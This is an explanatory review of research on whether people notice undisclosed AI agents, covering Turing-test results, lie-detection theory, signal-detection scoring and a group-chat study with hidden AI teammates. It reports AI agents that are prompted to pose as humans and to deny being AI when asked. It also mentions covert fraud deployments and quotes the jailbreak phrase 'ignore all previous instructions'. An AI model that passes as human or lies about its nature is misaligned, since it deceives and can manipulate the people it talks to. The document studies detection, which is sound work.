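# Measuring whether people can tell they are talking to a machine in deployed settings

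## From the laboratory Turing test to undisclosed machines in daily use

Researchers who study machine detection in deployed settings want to know how often people notice, without being told, that they are talking to a computer program. They study ordinary conversations, such as support chats, phone calls, exchanges on dating apps and threads in political forums. The subject draws on older work on Turing tests, in which judges try to tell people from programs, and on the psychology of how people detect lies.

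In an early case from May 1989, Mark Humphrys, a 21-year-old undergraduate at University College Dublin, connected a chatbot named MGonz to the internet and left the building for the day. A user at Drake University in Iowa sent Humphrys's account a "finger" command, a routine request for information about its owner, and got back a rude demand to speak in full sentences. The argument that followed lasted almost an hour and a half, according to the magazine extract in Longreads' *Atlantic Cover Story*. In *The Turing Test*, Humphrys writes that the user was convinced a human was on the other end.

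MGonz was a simple program of a kind that dates from the 1960s. Its successors today run on large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to hold a conversation. An AI agent is a system that uses an LLM to take part in a conversation or task without a person writing each message. A deployment is undisclosed if the operator has not told the people dealing with the agent that it is an AI agent. It is also covert if the operator actively presents the agent as a person. A shop that never mentions that its support chat uses an AI agent is running an undisclosed deployment, while a fraudster whose agent poses as a widowed engineer is running one that is both undisclosed and covert.

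### The imitation game

The laboratory baseline goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a less ambiguous one, based on a game for three people. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and must decide which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

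Many later accounts say that a machine passes Turing's game if judges are right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that these figures come from a separate prediction Turing made about machines around the year 2000. His criterion for the game compared two error rates.

In the version of the Turing test that researchers now treat as standard, the judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time. Both try to pass as the human, and the judge picks one. In a simpler two-party version, the judge chats with a single partner and decides whether it is a person. Jannai and colleagues ran the two-party version as an online game with over 1.5 million players. Wellyanto and colleagues report that after two-minute chats, the players were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner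 was a bot.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) tested LLMs on the harder version of the test. They released the work as a preprint in 2025 and published it in PNAS in May 2026. In earlier three-party tests, judges had correctly identified LLMs more than 90% of the time.

The first two studies used 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge wrote to a human and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human and gave a reason. The median round had eight messages. The software delayed the machines' replies according to message length.

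Some of the LLMs had only a minimal prompt, which told them they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge they were human, and gave background such as recent news. Others also had the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that the judges could tell a weak machine from a person.

In a third study, 205 Prolific workers played 15-minute games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5. The table shows the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human, which would be 50% with random guessing.

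| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

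The 73% is how often judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human when choosing between it and a person. An error could come from a machine that seemed human or from a person who did not, so the figure does not mean that 73% of people would take GPT-4.5 for a person in a support chat. Guesses would have split evenly, so the judges were responding to a difference between the machine and the person but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and the persona fitted that idea of a person better than the actual person did. They suggest that human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

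Llama's 56% win rate supports a weaker claim, because a test may find no difference from 50% only because it has too few games. Among the students, Llama won 49 of 108 games, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 55%, which is consistent with judges being right more than 60% of the time. GPT-5's result is also hard to compare with GPT-4.5's, because both the model and the time limit changed.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Operators outside the laboratory differ in how hard they try to make a machine seem human. A company that connects an LLM to its help desk with a plain prompt probably has a system closer to GPT-4.5 without the persona, which scored 36%, than to the version with it, which scored 73%. The results in text also do not apply directly to phone calls. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a preliminary Turing test of speech-to-speech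 systems, human judges were right 73% of the time.

Neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots predicted judges' accuracy in any of the three studies, and no other trait that Jones and Bergen measured had a consistent effect.

### How a deployed setting differs

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that people who meet strangers online should be much less confident that those strangers are human. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* describes dating apps as Turing tests in real time. But people using dating apps differ from judges in a Turing test, and some of the differences make machines harder to detect while others make them easier to detect.

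The judges in San Diego knew before the first message that exactly one of their two partners was a machine. Someone who writes to a support desk has no such warning, has no second partner for comparison, and does not know the base rate, which is the share of partners in that setting that are machines. The judges also had only to identify the machine, while a customer who wants a refund is using the messages to get it.

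Manners also limit how daters can test a match. Jones and Bergen's judges were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried a jailbreak, a stock phrase such as "ignore all previous instructions" that can make an LLM depart from its instructions. It is unclear whether the tricks themselves worked or whether better judges happened to use them. A dater who sends gibberish to a promising match risks offending a real person. Judges most often made small talk (61% of games), which daters do anyway. Questions about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful, perhaps because LLMs have learned from so much writing about them.

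In the field, contact with a machine can last for weeks, but there is little evidence so far that more time helps people detect it. In the five-minute games, judges did somewhat better against Llama when the conversation ran longer. In the 15-minute study, they still could not pick out either LLM, and the number of messages made no difference to their accuracy. Jones and Bergen leave open whether judges would do better with an hour or several hours.

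People in deployed settings may also be better at detecting machines because they have more to lose, though this has not been tested. A judge in a laboratory Turing test lost nothing by guessing wrong, whereas a person about to send money to a new acquaintance has a strong reason to look harder. But that reason only makes people more careful if it has occurred to them that the acquaintance might not exist.

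Checks outside the conversation probably matter most. The judge in a laboratory Turing test had only a text box, but a dater can ask to meet and a customer can ring the branch. *In their own words*, a study of fraud victims and near victims, cites 2002 research in which Park and colleagues asked people how they had discovered lies in their own lives. Information from third parties was the most common answer, at 32%, followed by physical evidence at 18%. People discovered only 14.9% of the lies as they were told. These figures cover only discovered lies, and people discovered most of those late, by which time a fraud victim may already have paid.

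Shared background may help as well. The students did better than the Prolific workers, and Jones and Bergen think it may have helped that they could ask fellow students about campus slang and lunch spots. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human over a fellow student. Closer acquaintance has been tested only on a small scale. Wellyanto and colleagues had 20 friends and colleagues of one of the paper's authors chat with that author and with an LLM system that drew on ten years of the author's messages. The participants picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which could easily happen by chance. Each conversation also had a set topic to prevent questions about shared memories, which a suspicious friend would ask first.

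### The truth-default

None of these advantages helps a person who never thinks to ask whether they are talking to a machine. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, has built a theory of deception around a similar lack of suspicion. In the truth-default state, people take others at face value and don't consider whether they are honest until something prompts them to. The corresponding default with machines is to assume that the other party is human.

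Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, argues that experimenters supply the trigger by asking participants about honesty. People who are asked do slightly better than chance. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* reports that Bond and DePaulo pooled results from 24,483 judges and found that they were correct 54% of the time overall, 47% for lies and 61% for truths. Levine holds that without the question, people catch almost no lies as they happen.

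Levine's favourite example is close to the case of machines. Psychologists often use confederates, research assistants who pose as fellow participants, and real participants almost never suspect them. This observation comes from a researcher's experience, not a count. Confederates are also human, and a machine may trigger suspicion in ways that they do not.

If Levine is right, detecting a machine in the field takes two steps. A person must first feel unprompted suspicion, a doubt that arises before anyone has raised the question, and must then judge correctly. A Turing test covers only the second step, because it measures prompted judgement, the answer people give once someone has asked them. Suppose that one machine conversation in ten raises a doubt, and that people who doubt reach the right answer six times in ten. People would then detect the machine in 6% of these conversations, although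 a laboratory test of the same people might well have shown 60%.

Warning everybody would help people detect more machines, but it would also make them doubt more real people. Distrust makes people better at catching lies but worse at recognising truths, and Levine reports that the gains and losses roughly cancel. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, which Wellyanto and colleagues cite, judges who were looking for machines accepted the human partners as human in only 66% of games.

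Some psychologists deny that people believe others by default. Their adaptive lie detector account holds that people who lack good cues rely on what they know about the setting, and that they believe others because most people are honest most of the time. The disagreement hardly matters while machines are rare. Once machines are common and people know it, the adaptive account implies that suspicion should rise without a specific trigger, while on Levine's theory each conversation still needs something to trigger doubt.

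### Mistaken identity before LLMs

The early documented cases involve people who had no reason to suspect a machine. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA in the 1960s, and a version of it ran at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a technology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Daniel Bobrow, who worked there, later described one case in *A Turing Test Passed*. One Saturday morning, a vice president came to the computer room hoping to use the computer for a demonstration. A note on the teletype asked visitors to type their messages there and end them with a period. The vice president did not realize the replies came from a program and took it for Bobrow. The mistake was reasonable because hardly any program could hold a conversation at the time.

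In a better-known story about ELIZA, the user knew she was talking to a machine. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary had watched the program take shape over many months, yet still insisted that he leave the room so she could talk to it in private. People can grow attached to a machine without mistaking it for a person, so their attachment is not evidence that they have made that mistake.

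In *How My Program Passed the Turing Test*, Humphrys (2008) attributes much of MGonz's success to surprise. Most chatbots run where people expect some bots among the humans, but nobody in 1989 expected one behind a student's account. Humphrys also credits the program's profanity and relentless aggression. Rudeness still misleads people, and one of Jones and Bergen's judges picked ELIZA as the human over a real person because the judge thought an AI would not be so rude.

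At one point in the argument, the user at Drake told MGonz that it sounded like "a goddamn robot that repeats everything". Humphrys, who had left the building and found out about the conversation only the next morning, nevertheless counts him as convinced that he was talking to a person. The user's description was accurate, but it is unclear from the words alone whether he meant it as an insult or was beginning to guess correctly.

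## How detection is measured and scored

People sometimes call other people robots, so an insult like the Drake user's is evidence of detection only if people aim it at machines more often than at each other. The same applies to any other sign of detection. Researchers therefore need both the hit rate, which is the share of machines that people call machines, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of humans that people call machines.

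### Why "percent fooled" misleads

Studies often report the percentage of people that a machine fooled. If nobody was unsure, this is 100% minus the hit rate. It means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose that 70% of customers take a shop's AI agent for a human employee. If 95% of customers take the shop's real employees for humans, customers are noticing something about the agent. If only 70% do, customers cannot tell the agent from the employees, even though 30% correctly called the agent a machine.

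The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test only one kind of case. In its example, a memory test shows a participant 25 faces, all from an earlier list, and the participant claims to recognise every one. The participant may have an excellent memory, or may remember nothing and say "yes" to every face. A study in which every partner is a machine has the same flaw, because a participant who calls every partner a machine will get a perfect score.

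*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) used a two-party test with both GPT-4 and human partners. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of games and real humans for humans in 67%, a statistically significant difference. The hit rate was therefore 46% and the false-alarm rate 33%, so the judges could distinguish GPT-4 from a human, though not well. The paper's title reflects only the 54% figure, which is close to 50%.

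The 50% benchmark applies to the three-party test. In a two-party test, judges perform at chance when they label machines human as often as they label people human, even if that rate isn't 50%. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) discusses this stricter standard and reports that none of the models it tested met it, although GPT-4 with one prompt passed as human in 49.7% of 855 games.

### Sensitivity and response bias

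Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one answer. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains how to apply it. Each conversation partner seems more or less machine-like to the person judging, and this impression varies among both humans and machines because some people write stiffly and some machines make good jokes. The person says "machine" when the impression is stronger than some threshold, called the criterion. People with a low criterion correctly identify more machines but also mistake more humans for machines.

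Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression that machines make and the average impression that humans make. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the impressions vary. Researchers calculate it from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the normal distribution, or bell curve, that has that share of the distribution below it, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Someone with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% therefore has a d′ of about 2. Someone whose two rates are equal has a d′ of 0, which is chance performance.

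The simpler measure, subtracting one rate from the other, understates differences between rare events. Rates of 54% and 46% give a d′ of 0.20, while rates of 10% and 2% give a d′ of 0.77, although both pairs are eight points apart. Rates in the field will often be this low because few people accuse anybody of being a machine unless someone asks them.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) hid AI agents among the members of small online groups. Participants had a hit rate of about 0.32 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.28, so d′ = z(0.32) − z(0.28) = −0.468 + 0.583, or about 0.12. The 95% interval runs from just below zero to 0.26, so participants were at chance or slightly above it. With equal numbers of humans and machines, they would be right 52% of the time, by the formula in the University of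 Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory* (0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates).

Response bias is a tendency to answer "human" or "machine" regardless of who is there. One measure, c, is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. It is zero for someone with no leaning and positive for someone reluctant to say "machine". In the group chats, c was about 0.5, a considerable leaning towards "human".

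Yan and colleagues call the bias slight because they measured it with β rather than c. Their β was 1.065, where 1 means no bias. But the logarithm of β equals c multiplied by sensitivity, d′, so when d′ is close to zero, β is close to 1 however strong the bias is. Stanislaw and Todorov report that many researchers now recommend c, partly because changes in sensitivity do not affect it.

The percentage of correct answers mixes sensitivity with bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares a participant whose hit and false-alarm rates are 84% and 16% with one whose rates are 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%, because the second is more inclined to say "yes".

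d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of response bias only if the impressions that machines make and those that humans make both follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal standard deviations particularly doubtful. In studies of machine detection, a hundred conversations with one LLM under one prompt may well vary less than conversations with a hundred different people. Yes-or-no answers cannot reveal whether this is so. Researchers can find out by asking people how sure they are on a scale, because each point on the scale then gives its own pair of rates.

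Field studies also cannot calculate a finite d′ when nobody accuses a human, because z(0) is minus infinity. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of machines and to the number of humans. The result then depends heavily on the size of the study. If 10% of people who talk to a machine accuse it of being one and nobody accuses a human, the corrected d′ is about 1.0 with 40 people in each group and about 1.7 with 400. Studies with so few accusations should report the raw counts alongside d′.

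### "Not sure" answers

Many studies let people answer "not sure", and researchers must then decide how to count those answers. In the group chats, participants made 685 judgements of AI agents: 217 "AI", 358 "human" and 110 "not sure". They made 887 judgements of humans: 245 "AI", 495 "human" and 147 "not sure". The table shows the rates under three ways of counting the "not sure" answers.

| "Not sure" counts as | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
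|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accusation | 32% | 28% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Nothing (dropped) | 38% | 33% | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| An accusation | 48% | 44% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The same answers can thus give a hit rate of 32% or 48%. Yan and colleagues state that they excluded "not sure" answers from the rates, but their published rates use all the judgements as the denominator, as in the top row. Their 32% is therefore not directly comparable with a hit rate from a study that did exclude the unsure answers.

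The choice hardly affects d′ here because participants were unsure about AI agents and humans equally often, about 16% of the time. It would matter a lot if machines left people unsure more often than humans did. Suppose people identify 30 of 100 machines as machines and are unsure about another 30, while they mistake 30 of 100 humans for machines and are unsure about only 5. If "not sure" counts as a miss, both rates are 30% and d′ is zero, which hides the difference in how people responded to machines and humans. If the researcher drops those answers, the hit rate becomes 43%, the false-alarm rate 32% and d′ about 0.3.

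If a safeguard relies on users to report machines, it makes sense to count "not sure" as a miss, since an unsure user probably won't report anything. Dropping the "not sure" answers suits measuring how accurate people are when they do choose human or machine.

### How often an accusation is right

A person who suspects a particular partner wants to know the chance that the suspicion is correct. The answer depends on the base rate as well as on the hit and false-alarm rates, and Bayes' rule combines the three:

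share of accusations that are right = (b × H) / (b × H + (1 − b) × F)

Here b is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversation partners (5%) are machines. At the group-chat rates, people accuse 16 of the 50 machines (32%) and 266 of the 950 humans (28%). Only 16 of the 282 accusations, about 5.7%, are right.

The accusation barely changes the chance that the partner is a machine. That chance was 5% beforehand, and it would have fallen to 4.7% if the person had said "human" instead. At a base rate of 50%, which is typical of laboratory tests, 53% of the accusations would be right, although the judges would be no better at telling machines from people.

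Much better judges would also be wrong in most of their accusations. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, they would accuse 42 of 50 machines and 152 of 950 humans, so about 22% of their accusations would be right. When machines are rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high hit rate. People who catch just 32% of machines would be right in most of their accusations if they accused fewer than 1.7% of humans.

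Overall accuracy doesn't help here either. When 5% of partners are machines, someone who never suspects anybody judges 95% of partners correctly, while people with the group-chat rates judge 70% correctly.

These calculations use rates from people who had to answer a question. People who accuse a partner without being asked may have stronger grounds, so more of their accusations may be right. To check this, researchers would need both rates for unprompted accusations and the setting's base rate, which nobody outside the operator knows in most deployments.

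### Putting three-party tests on the same scale

In a three-party test, the judge picks one of two witnesses, so there is no separate hit rate or false-alarm rate. Sensitivity comes from the share of correct choices:

d′ = √2 × z(share correct)

The formula includes √2 because the judge compares two impressions, and the difference between them varies more than either one does. Jones and Bergen's judges picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73% of the five-minute games, so they were right in 27%. Since z(0.27) is about −0.61, multiplying by √2 gives a d′ of about −0.87.

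The d′ of −0.87 for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much further from zero than the 0.12 from the group chats, so the judges separated GPT-4.5 from people fairly well, but in the wrong direction. In principle, judges like these could improve by reversing their answers, which would not help judges with a d′ of zero. The same formula gives about 0.5 for GPT-4.5 without the persona and about 1.0 for ELIZA.

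Stanislaw and Todorov mention only two sources of negative values: sampling error and participants mixing up the two responses. Studies of machine detection need to allow for a third, because a machine can fit people's idea of a human better than humans do.

The conversion puts the numbers on one scale, but the tasks still differ. It assumes that judges do not favor one side of the screen and that they would form the same impression of each partner if they met that partner alone.

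### Ways of finding out whether people noticed

All the calculations above require a record of who noticed they were talking to a machine. Researchers can get this record in several ways, but the more directly they ask people, the more they risk prompting a suspicion those people didn't already have.

The least intrusive method is to look for signs of suspicion in the conversation, such as a remark about sounding scripted, a sudden change to one-word replies or an abrupt departure. The researcher asks no questions, so they cannot have created the suspicion. But people who notice a machine and carry on as before leave no sign, so the count will usually be too low. It can also be too high, because people sometimes call human staff "robots" when they are slow or scripted, and they leave conversations for many reasons. Purchases are even less direct evidence, since a customer who buys nothing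 may not want the product. Whoever reads the transcripts should not know which partners were machines, or they may read suspicion into ambiguous remarks like the one at Drake.

Complaints are clearer evidence of detection than traces, but they are rarer. To complain, people must notice the machine, mind it, know where to complain and think it worth the trouble. A low number of complaints may mean that customers did not notice the machine, or that they noticed but did not complain because they got their refund.

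Bot checks, in which a person asks whether the partner is a machine or sets a task they expect a machine to fail, take less effort. These checks reveal doubt, but the person may still decide that the partner is human. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) quote a participant who asked a chat partner about using AI, accepted the explanation and was later astonished to learn that the new friend was not real. Counting bot checks as detections would include this participant and so overstate detection among people who voice their doubts. It would also miss people who have doubts but don't mention them.

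Researchers can ask an open question after the conversation to reach people who said nothing during it. They might ask what the partner was like, or whether anything seemed odd, without mentioning machines. Someone who brings up a machine in reply had probably thought of it already. This method also tends to undercount detection, because it misses people who noticed but forgot, or who thought the partner's manners or opinions more worth mentioning. Asking whether anything seemed odd can instead lead to overcounting if it prompts people to look for something odd.

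Researchers have to ask for open-ended impressions before they ask participants to judge whether a partner is human. Yan and colleagues asked for a written impression of each teammate only after participants had rated the teammate's humanness and chosen between "human", "AI" and "not sure". Participants who mentioned robotic writing might therefore have been explaining the answer they had just given rather than remembering the chat.

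A direct question, such as "Was your partner a person or an AI?", gets an answer from everyone and makes both rates easy to calculate. It is the best of these methods for measuring prompted judgement. It doesn't show when people became suspicious, because someone who worked out the answer during the chat and someone who first considered it on reading the question give the same response. It will usually overestimate unprompted suspicion.

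The most intrusive method is recall after debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what was hidden from them and then ask whether they had noticed. Participants may claim that they had because they now know the right answer and may be embarrassed to have been taken in. Recall can still bring out details that people had not thought relevant, but it overestimates how many noticed at the time more than any other method here.

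Researchers can use several of these methods in one study if they start with the least intrusive. They can save the transcript, ask an open question, then a direct one, and finally reveal whether the partner was a machine. Each answer needs a timestamp so that nobody can revise it later. The study also needs a group of participants who talk to humans and go through the same steps, because any step can produce false alarms.

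### How a question can create suspicion

Participants try to work out what a study is about, and many want to be helpful, which can bias their answers. Psychologists call this a demand effect. Someone who reads "Was your partner a person or an AI?" can reasonably infer that some partners were AI agents. Participants who had not suspected anything may then search their memory for clues, and they will find some, because humans also reply too fast, repeat themselves or sound formal.

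In the group chats, participants called 28% of their human teammates AI. Asking about AI probably prompted some of this suspicion, since more than a quarter of the people in an ordinary online discussion are unlikely to seem like machines to their teammates if nobody raises the subject. Some participants may also have been suspicious already, because they knew they were in a study and may have heard that researchers use bots. The figure combines both kinds of suspicion, and researchers cannot separate them without asking an open question before they mention AI.

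Stanislaw and Todorov describe a similar problem in research on hypnosis. People under hypnosis sometimes recall more, but they also report more things that never happened. Hypnosis might improve memory, which would raise sensitivity, or people might feel obliged to report memories they are unsure of, which would only shift response bias. A demand effect in a study of machine detection should also appear mainly as a shift in bias, with more accusations against both machines and humans. If so, d′ from a direct question may be roughly right even when the hit rate is far too high. This no longer holds if the question also makes people better at judging, which it may do by prompting them to think back over the conversation more carefully.

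Demand effects can also lead participants to hide their suspicion. Participants may keep quiet if they think the researcher wants the deception to succeed, or if they worry that admitting suspicion will spoil the data and cost them their payment.

Surveys about daily life have a related problem, because answers depend partly on how well people recognise AI. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that tests draft survey questions on simulated participants to find misunderstandings. One draft asked how often, in the past 30 days, people thought they had come across online content made or substantially changed by AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI reasoned that it might not recognise such content and answered "rarely", while one who knew more expected to spot it and answered "often". The tool's criticism was that a single question cannot separate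 how much AI content there was from how much of it people could recognise. Real people may reason differently from simulated ones, but the same objection applies to asking people how often they have talked to an undisclosed machine.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning the truth, that one had seen it coming. A late reply or a forgotten name that seemed unremarkable during the conversation may look like an obvious clue after the debriefing, and people may sincerely remember having been suspicious. Gressel and colleagues suggest hindsight bias as the most plausible explanation for a result in their study, where 20 of 22 participants picked out the AI partner, but only after learning that one of their two partners was an AI.

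Hindsight bias cannot fully explain such a result. It can make people overconfident about what they noticed earlier, but it cannot help them pick the machine from two partners if nobody has said which it was. To choose correctly so often, the participants must have drawn on information from the conversations. The announcement also made their task easier, because they now knew that exactly one partner was a machine and could compare the two, much as the judge does in a three-party test. Their success is good evidence that people can identify a machine once they have a reason to look for it, but it doesn't show that they had done so before the announcement.

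Hindsight bias distorts what people say after learning that their partner was a machine, such as "I suspected it all along." To estimate how many of these claims are false, a researcher would have to tell some people with human partners that they had been talking to a machine and count how many also claimed to have known. This would deceive them a second time. It is much simpler to ask people what they suspect before telling them what their partner was.

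### Why exposed covert deployments give no detection rate

Newspapers, courts and forum moderators sometimes expose a covert deployment after it has run for weeks or months. These cases involve real people with no researcher asking questions, but the records rarely show how many people encountered the machine or how many of them noticed it was one. A detection rate is the second number divided by the first.

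Deployments that nobody noticed are missing from the record. Suppose that operators run 100 covert deployments, that users uncover 10 of them, and that leaks or confessions reveal 5 others. Users uncovered two thirds of the 15 known cases, but only 10% of all the deployments. Collecting more cases in the same way would not correct this, because a deployment is more likely to be recorded if users notice the machine. Gressel and colleagues faced a similar gap when they counted suspected scam sites in Southeast Asia. They identified over 500 and thought that many more probably remained undiscovered.

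Selection can also push the estimate down. Reporters may prefer stories in which a machine fooled everybody, and an operator whose agent failed within minutes may shut it down before there is anything to report. Without knowing how a case came to light, nobody can tell whether the recorded cases overstate or understate how often people detect machines.

Cases that came to light for reasons other than users' suspicion are more useful. If an operator confesses or a court forces the release of company records, the case becomes known whether or not any user had noticed the machine. Even then, the number of people exposed is often unknown. A post by an AI agent may have had ten readers or ten thousand, and a support chat's log may not show how many different customers used it.

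People who say nothing may still have recognised the machine. They may be too polite to mention it, or may not care as long as they get an answer. A forum may also forbid its members to accuse one another of being bots, so suspicious members who follow the rules will not say so publicly. They might report the account privately, but an outsider who sees only the public thread will count them as fooled.

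Accusations against real people are even harder to find, because a person who gets called a bot usually just denies it and moves on, while a machine's exposure makes news. A case in which a machine was exposed can prove that it went unchallenged for a given time, or that a particular user caught it. To calculate a false-alarm rate, researchers would also need to know how often users in the same place accused humans, and to confirm that those accounts were human.

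## Suspicion that arises without a prompt, and the cues behind it

To measure unprompted suspicion, researchers have to let people talk to machines without mentioning machines, and then find evidence of what those people thought. Yan and colleagues came close to this in their group chats. Participants expected to work with other participants and heard nothing about AI teammates until after the chat, when the researchers asked them to label each teammate "human", "AI" or "not sure". The labels were prompted, but participants based them on a conversation in which nobody had told them to look for a machine.

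### Group chats with undisclosed AI teammates

The results cover 786 people from Prolific in 471 groups. Each group had three members, up to two of them AI agents, and ten minutes to discuss one of three problems by text: how to rank salvaged items after a plane crash in the snow, whom a self-driving car should save, or the plot of a film. All members, human or AI, appeared under plain names such as Kevin, Stuart and Bob.

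Yan and colleagues shaped the agents with prompts alone. The prompts asked for casual messages of at most 20 words, with some lowercase, small spelling mistakes, references to everyday life and no em dashes. Supportive agents praised other people's ideas, while contrarian agents questioned them. If a teammate asked whether an agent was an AI, the agent had to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". Each agent scanned the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting each time, so it wrote roughly one message every 50 seconds.

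Participants each labelled two teammates, giving 1,572 judgements. Their overall d′ was 0.12, close to chance, with a hit rate of 32% and a false-alarm rate of 28%. They did no better in groups with two humans and one agent, where they could compare the agent with another person in the same chat. In these groups, d′ was 0.017 with a contrarian agent and −0.068 with a supportive one.

Two of the tasks may have made participants think of AI, because one involved a film that had to feature an artificial general intelligence and the other involved a self-driving car. False alarms were slightly more common in those tasks (28% for the film and 29% for the car) than in the survival ranking (26%), but differences this small could easily arise by chance.

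Participants noticed a small difference between AI and human teammates that was hard to see in their labels. Before labelling their teammates, they rated how human each one seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. AI agents averaged 5.10 and humans 5.40, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is about 0.18 standard deviations, close to the d′ from the labels. Participants were probably a little better than chance at telling the two apart, but not by enough to help anyone tell whether a particular teammate was an AI.

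Yan and colleagues also conclude that participants were uniformly poor at the task, with no skilled minority. But each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to test this. Under their scoring method, someone who judged one agent and one human could only get a d′ of −1.35, 0 or 1.35, so a skilled judge could get the same score as a lucky one.

Random error in the individual d′ values also weakens the finding that AI literacy did not help, because it pulls the correlation towards zero and could hide a modest benefit. Among the 349 participants with a score on an AI literacy test, the correlation between that score and d′ was 0.075 (95% interval −0.030 to 0.179). Still, knowledge of LLMs did not predict accuracy in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests either.

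An earlier paper, *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), almost certainly reports the same experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. It gives the same outcome, with participants identifying 30.8% of AI teammates and calling 27.6% of human teammates AI. Both papers describe 905 people, with identical counts for gender, age, region, employment and education. The tasks, timing rules and a 15-person pilot study also match. The experiment recruited its participants in August and September 2025.

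The 2025 paper includes all 905 people in its final sample, while the 2026 paper analyses 786 of them. Most of the other 119 are probably the 90 people who worked with one supportive and one contrarian agent, a condition that appears only in the 2025 paper.

Yan, Han and colleagues add that the agents influenced groups whose members mostly failed to identify them. In groups of two humans and one contrarian agent, people felt less safe speaking up than in all-human groups, by about two thirds of a standard deviation. The contrarian agent also lowered the quality of the discussion and a supportive agent raised it, according to raters who did not know which groups had agents. These effects remained after adjusting for how well each participant had told agents from humans, though the adjustment is rough because each person gave only two labels.

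### Cues that people used and cues that worked

A cue helps people detect machines only if it differs between machines and humans and people interpret the difference correctly. To test both conditions, Yan and colleagues measured ten features of each teammate's messages, then used them to predict which teammates participants would call AI and, separately, which were AI.

The table gives the results for five of the features, recalculated as odds ratios. Each number is the factor by which the odds are multiplied when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, so 1 means no change. Brackets hold 95% intervals. The right-hand column covers only groups with two humans and one agent.

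| Feature of a teammate's messages | Odds that participants called the teammate AI | Odds that the teammate was AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slower replies | 0.81 (0.67–0.97) | 0.95 (0.50–1.81) |
| More conversational words | 0.79 (0.65–0.96) | 10.8 (3.3–35.5) |
| More function words | 0.96 (0.80–1.14) | 0.25 (0.14–0.44) |
| More positive tone | 1.11 (0.95–1.31) | 3.1 (1.4–6.8) |
| More varied vocabulary | 1.00 (0.87–1.14) | 1.5 (1.1–2.0) |

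Conversational words, such as "yeah", "lol" and "um", were the strongest sign of an AI agent, but participants took them as a sign of a human. The agents probably used so many of these words because their prompts required casual language in at least 90% of messages, and they seem to have overdone it. The agents also used fewer function words (such as "the", "of" and "it"), sounded more positive and had a more varied vocabulary. None of these three differences had a clear effect on participants' answers.

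Participants treated speed as a sign of a machine and were less likely to suspect teammates who replied slowly. However, reply times did not distinguish agents from people in these chats, because the software had slowed the agents down. When Yan and colleagues pooled all the groups, teammates who replied slowly were more likely to be AI, although pooling mixes groups with different numbers of agents.

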